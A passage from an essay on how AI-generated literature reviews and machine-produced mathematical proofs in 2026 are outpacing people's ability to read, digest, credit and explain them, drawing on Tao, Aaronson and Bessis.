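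By December 2026, arXiv did not seem to have published figures on how many surveys it had turned away or how many had come back after peer review. Without those figures, nobody can tell whether the rule mostly removed bibliographies or also kept out useful work.

### How well AI systems review literature

Machine-written reviews can be good, at least when the method is fixed. In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (2025), Christian Cao and colleagues tested a system called otto-SR against pairs of human reviewers. Otto-SR used two models from early 2025, GPT-4.1 to select studies and o3-mini to extract data.

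| | otto-SR | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant studies correctly included | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Irrelevant studies correctly excluded | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Data extracted correctly | 93.1% | 79.7% |

The system then repeated and updated twelve Cochrane reviews in two days. In three of them, the new results changed whether a finding was statistically significant. The system still got 7% of items wrong, or about one in fourteen, but the people made nearly three times as many mistakes.

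However, the original Cochrane reviewers had already chosen the questions and decided which studies counted as relevant. The test therefore shows that AI can carry out a review with clear rules, but provides little evidence about whether it can write them.

A slightly earlier test, *OpenScholar* (2024) by Akari Asai and colleagues, used open-ended research questions from computer science, physics, neuroscience and biomedicine. GPT-4o invented 78–90% of its citations when it answered without searching the literature. With a system that searched 45 million papers, its citations were about as accurate as experts', and expert judges preferred its answers to ones written by other experts 70% of the time. Both tests used models that are now well out of date, so current systems probably make fewer errors. Neither test measured whether readers learned more from the machine's version.

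AI drafting can reduce the number of readers needed to make an explanation worth writing. If it cuts the writing time from 150 hours to 5, and the explanation still saves each reader an hour and has an even chance of staying relevant, 10 readers are enough instead of 300. But readers have to find it first. Suppose ten surveys cover a subject, only one is good, and a reader needs 20 minutes to reject each bad one. On average, the reader spends an hour and a half rejecting four or five bad surveys to find the one that saves an hour, a problem Olah and Carter would call noise.

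### More proofs than people can read

The second effect is clearest in mathematics and theoretical computer science. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results. According to Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, some came with computer-checked proofs in the language Lean, but people appeared to have understood almost none of the results yet.

One of the papers proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is computationally infeasible to improve even slightly on the best known approximation. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for much of her career, found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". It cited earlier work without explaining why that work applied, and many of the citations were irrelevant.

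By mid-October, OpenAI's repository listed 719 manuscripts, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). Reading them all would take one person 2,157 hours, more than a working year, at three hours each, the reading time used earlier to illustrate Olah and Carter's formula. No mathematician needs to read them all, but a paper like the one Moshkovitz described would probably take much longer than three hours.

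People who explain results for others cannot keep up either. In November, Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that he could not write a post about every major result. He made an exception for this proof because the conjecture is named partly after him.

Unread papers can also contain unnoticed discoveries. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that two outside mathematicians found one in an OpenAI paper on multiplying matrices. While proving the paper's main theorem, the model had also proved a new kind of lower bound on circuit size, which OpenAI had missed.

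### Tao on digestion

The mathematician Terence Tao explains this backlog by dividing the work on a problem into stages. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), he argues that somebody has to generate a proof and verify it, and then the community has to digest it. Digestion includes writing a readable account, refereeing and publishing it, and what Tao calls canonicalization. In this last stage, mathematicians restate the result in its natural generality, replace the first proof with the right one, connect the result to related ones and put it in textbooks. Tao thinks canonicalization is the slowest and most valuable stage.

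AI has sped up generating and verifying proofs more than digesting them, so unfinished work piles up, which Tao calls "proof indigestion". Journals, hiring rules and prizes date from a time when proofs were scarce. By June, journal editors were already receiving more AI proofs than they could vet, according to Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*.

Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for solving a problem first and more for digesting the solution. He also suggests that authors should not publish a result unless they can show that they could give a clear, expert-level talk about it. In his view, a proof that no human can explain is incomplete, even if a computer has verified it.

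### Credit for clarifying a machine's proof

Some researchers now do this clarifying work openly. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. For decades, the best method that made no random choices took very slightly longer than linear time, which is time proportional to the size of the network. On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song presented a linear-time method that makes no random choices in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*.

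Aaronson, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), quotes researchers who described their part as carefully verifying an argument, then simplifying and clarifying it. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra, with minimal human intellectual input.

Other researchers quickly used the result. A preprint dated four days later gave an explicit limit of 944 comparisons per link. Before the end of the month, Zadeh (2026), in *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree*, had adapted a procedure from the original paper to bring the limit below 5.824 and proved that some networks need more than 1.641. Zadeh developed the arguments and drafted the text with AI tools. The quick follow-up work suggests that the clarified version was usable, although people with such tools might have managed with the model's raw output.

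Zadeh's history of the problem credits the breakthrough to "Khanna–Putterman–Song", though the three were candid about their role. The Leiden Declaration, a statement on AI that the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June 2026, states that credit and responsibility should continue to belong to humans. If mathematicians follow it, clarifying an AI's proof may bring more credit than clarifying a colleague's.

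But that credit is contested. In another case in 2026, Anthropic gave two specialists a proof, produced by one of its internal models, that several basic problems have faster algorithms than theorists had believed. The specialists cut parts that the model had reinvented unnecessarily, removed needless algebraic language, added missing citations and strengthened the result. They said on the first page that they had not found the proof. Some colleagues were still angry that the company had approached these two and not others, and one of the two was reluctant to submit the paper to STOC.

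The same specialist had unpublished notes from 2023 about a similar approach that had failed. She gave the notes and two published papers to two publicly available models, and both found the key step in under half an hour. Without the notes, neither model succeeded in three attempts. The experiment was tiny, but it suggests that clear accounts of unfinished ideas, including failed ones, may now be worth more because AI systems can use them too.

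Being first may also mean less than it did, because when several people can get a proof by asking a model for it, priority partly rewards whoever asks first. Hall's *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* describes how a doctoral student at MIT and two cryptographers in California used the same model in different ways in 2026 and both ended up with a proof.

### Bessis on the theorem economy

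David Bessis, a former research mathematician who founded a machine learning company, thinks his old profession misjudged the value of understanding. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (April 2026), he argued that mathematicians had treated theorems as a proxy for understanding, which is harder to measure. Proving a famous conjecture usually required new concepts, so a proof was good evidence that its author had developed some. Mathematicians got jobs only for their theorems, but the same person normally produced both the theorem and the concepts behind it.

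David Bessis uses himself as an example. He became well known for proving a conjecture about reflection groups, which are built from mirror symmetries. The proof depended on a definition from another paper, which he considers his most original and never submitted to a journal. He calls the David who proved the conjecture a "social parasite" on the David who wrote the definition.

AI can produce a correct proof without giving people new ideas they can use, which breaks the link between theorems and concepts. Bessis's main example is the startup Math Inc, which used AI to translate Maryna Viazovska's work on sphere packing into about 200,000 lines of Lean. Volunteers who maintain Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, had spent years on the same project and wanted definitions that others could reuse. Math Inc took the credit for finishing first, and Bessis thinks nobody now has much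 reason to clean up its version.

He also imagined an AI company producing a two-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a year, though he did not expect exactly that to happen. A proof appeared seven months later, and Aaronson, in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), put its length at 17.4 million lines of Lean.

Several replies limit the argument. A mathematics professor commenting on the essay said the mathematicians he knew did not seem to rank people this way, and suspected the problem was worse at elite universities. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) suggests that proof became dominant because it was the only way to check intuitions on a large scale. Bessis partly agrees, saying that judging people by their theorems reduced nepotism. A committee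 that rewarded insight directly would have to decide whose insight was real.

AI may also learn to produce concepts. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman predicts AI will propose new conjectures and insightful definitions within a few years. It argues that AI's growing ability to find proofs does not justify this prediction, and that understanding is the deeper goal. If Tsimerman is right, definitions will become as poor a sign of human understanding as theorems.

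Thurston's work on foliations apparently helped drive mathematicians out of the field, which suggests that the proxy was unreliable long before AI. Bessis's claim that mathematicians undervalued understanding therefore does not depend on how capable AI becomes, but AI makes the mistake more harmful.

### New money and venues

Some institutions have started to pay people to digest AI results. On 15 October 2026 the Simons Foundation (2026) announced a $15 million effort, with OpenAI and Anthropic as partners, to help mathematicians adapt to AI. Part of its purpose is to pay mathematicians to evaluate AI results. If all the money went to the 719 manuscripts then in OpenAI's repository, each would get about $21,000, which could pay for a few months of a postdoc's time. But the repository is growing, and the effort has other aims.

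Later that month, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), OpenAI called its manuscripts "a form of raw research data". It had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organise groups to understand three new results. This resembles the seminar at Orsay that worked out Thurston's notes on surfaces. But OpenAI chooses the experts, so early access may become a privilege.

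Tao lists *Mathematical Discourse*, a peer-reviewed video journal for research talks, among the new venues. It gives authors publication credit for explaining a result aloud, which is close to what his test requires. Hiring has apparently changed less. No major mathematics department seems to have announced that it gives exposition and theorems equal weight, and the money and venues are too recent to have affected many careers.

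### Whether AI can do the digesting

If AI can also explain its results, the shortage of human explainers may not last. Moshkovitz could not follow the Unique Games paper alone, but when she asked Astra what one component of the paper achieved, the model assembled an answer from claims scattered through the text. In the second round of a test called First Proof, experts graded AI solutions to ten unpublished research problems for both correctness and exposition. Tao reports that for seven of the ten problems, at least one solution needed no more than minor revisions. The models were publicly available in May 2026, and each solution cost tens to hundreds of dollars.

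That result is a best case, since four systems tried each problem and one success was enough. Tao finds AI exposition mixed in general. The grammar is nearly flawless, but the text often explains trivial steps at length and the new idea only briefly. He also worries about proofs that read too smoothly. A human author's apologetic remark or unusually careful lemma shows readers where the difficulty is, and polishing can remove these clues.

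Canonicalization looks harder for models. In April, Bessis judged that they had almost no ability to do it, and people still had to simplify that autumn's results. But such judgments go out of date quickly. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that in December 2025 the mathematician Hugo Duminil-Copin described AI as useful mainly for writing and transcription. By the following August, he reported that the best models surpassed him on some tasks.

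The writing may also be poor because a company that wants to show that its model can solve famous problems has a stronger reason to optimise for correct proofs than for readable papers. If so, more training on exposition might improve the writing quickly. The Moshkovitz example suggests that a model can already explain parts of a paper much better than the paper does.

Even perfect explanations would leave readers with work to do. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* describes Tao's view that slow human proofs have a valuable side effect, because people develop expertise while working on them. A personal AI tutor might reduce the hours each reader needs, but readers would still have to put in some time.

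Testing readers on new problems would show whether they learn a theorem as well from a machine's account as from an expert's, but nobody seems to have done this for the 2026 results.

### Fields with no proof checker

Mathematicians can trust a verified proof before they understand it. The Decoder's *Terence Tao argues AI could bring division of labor to math* quotes Tao's rule that the amount of automation people can usefully apply is roughly proportional to how strictly they verify the output. By that rule, a field without settled methods should use much less automation for synthesis. No program can confirm that a survey of AI alignment has described the three ideals of alignment fairly or identified the most important disagreement.

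Software can easily test whether a cited paper supports the sentence that cites it, but checking a survey with each school of thought still requires people.

Suppose a synthesis takes 110 hours to research and draft, and another 40 to check with the rival schools. If AI cuts the research and drafting to 10 hours, the total falls from 150 hours to 50, so 100 readers can justify the work instead of 300. This would be a large gain for a small field. But an author could cut the total to 10 hours by skipping the checks, and most readers could not tell the difference.

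Errors may also become more alike. Leng's one-sided reviews of diet after heart attacks at least disagreed with one another. If ten authors draft their surveys with the same model, all ten may adopt the same vocabulary and leave out the same minority view, which readers could easily mistake for agreement among experts. Authors could reduce this risk by starting from different schools' reading lists and having critics from other schools edit the drafts.

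Tao's test of giving a talk may work better in such fields than any rule about who wrote the text. An author could present a synthesis to members of the schools it covers and answer their questions about cases it does not mention. An author who understood the dispute could do well even after using AI to draft the text, but someone who had only copied a model's summary would probably struggle. The session would take an afternoon and would also let each school correct the survey before newcomers learned the field from it.
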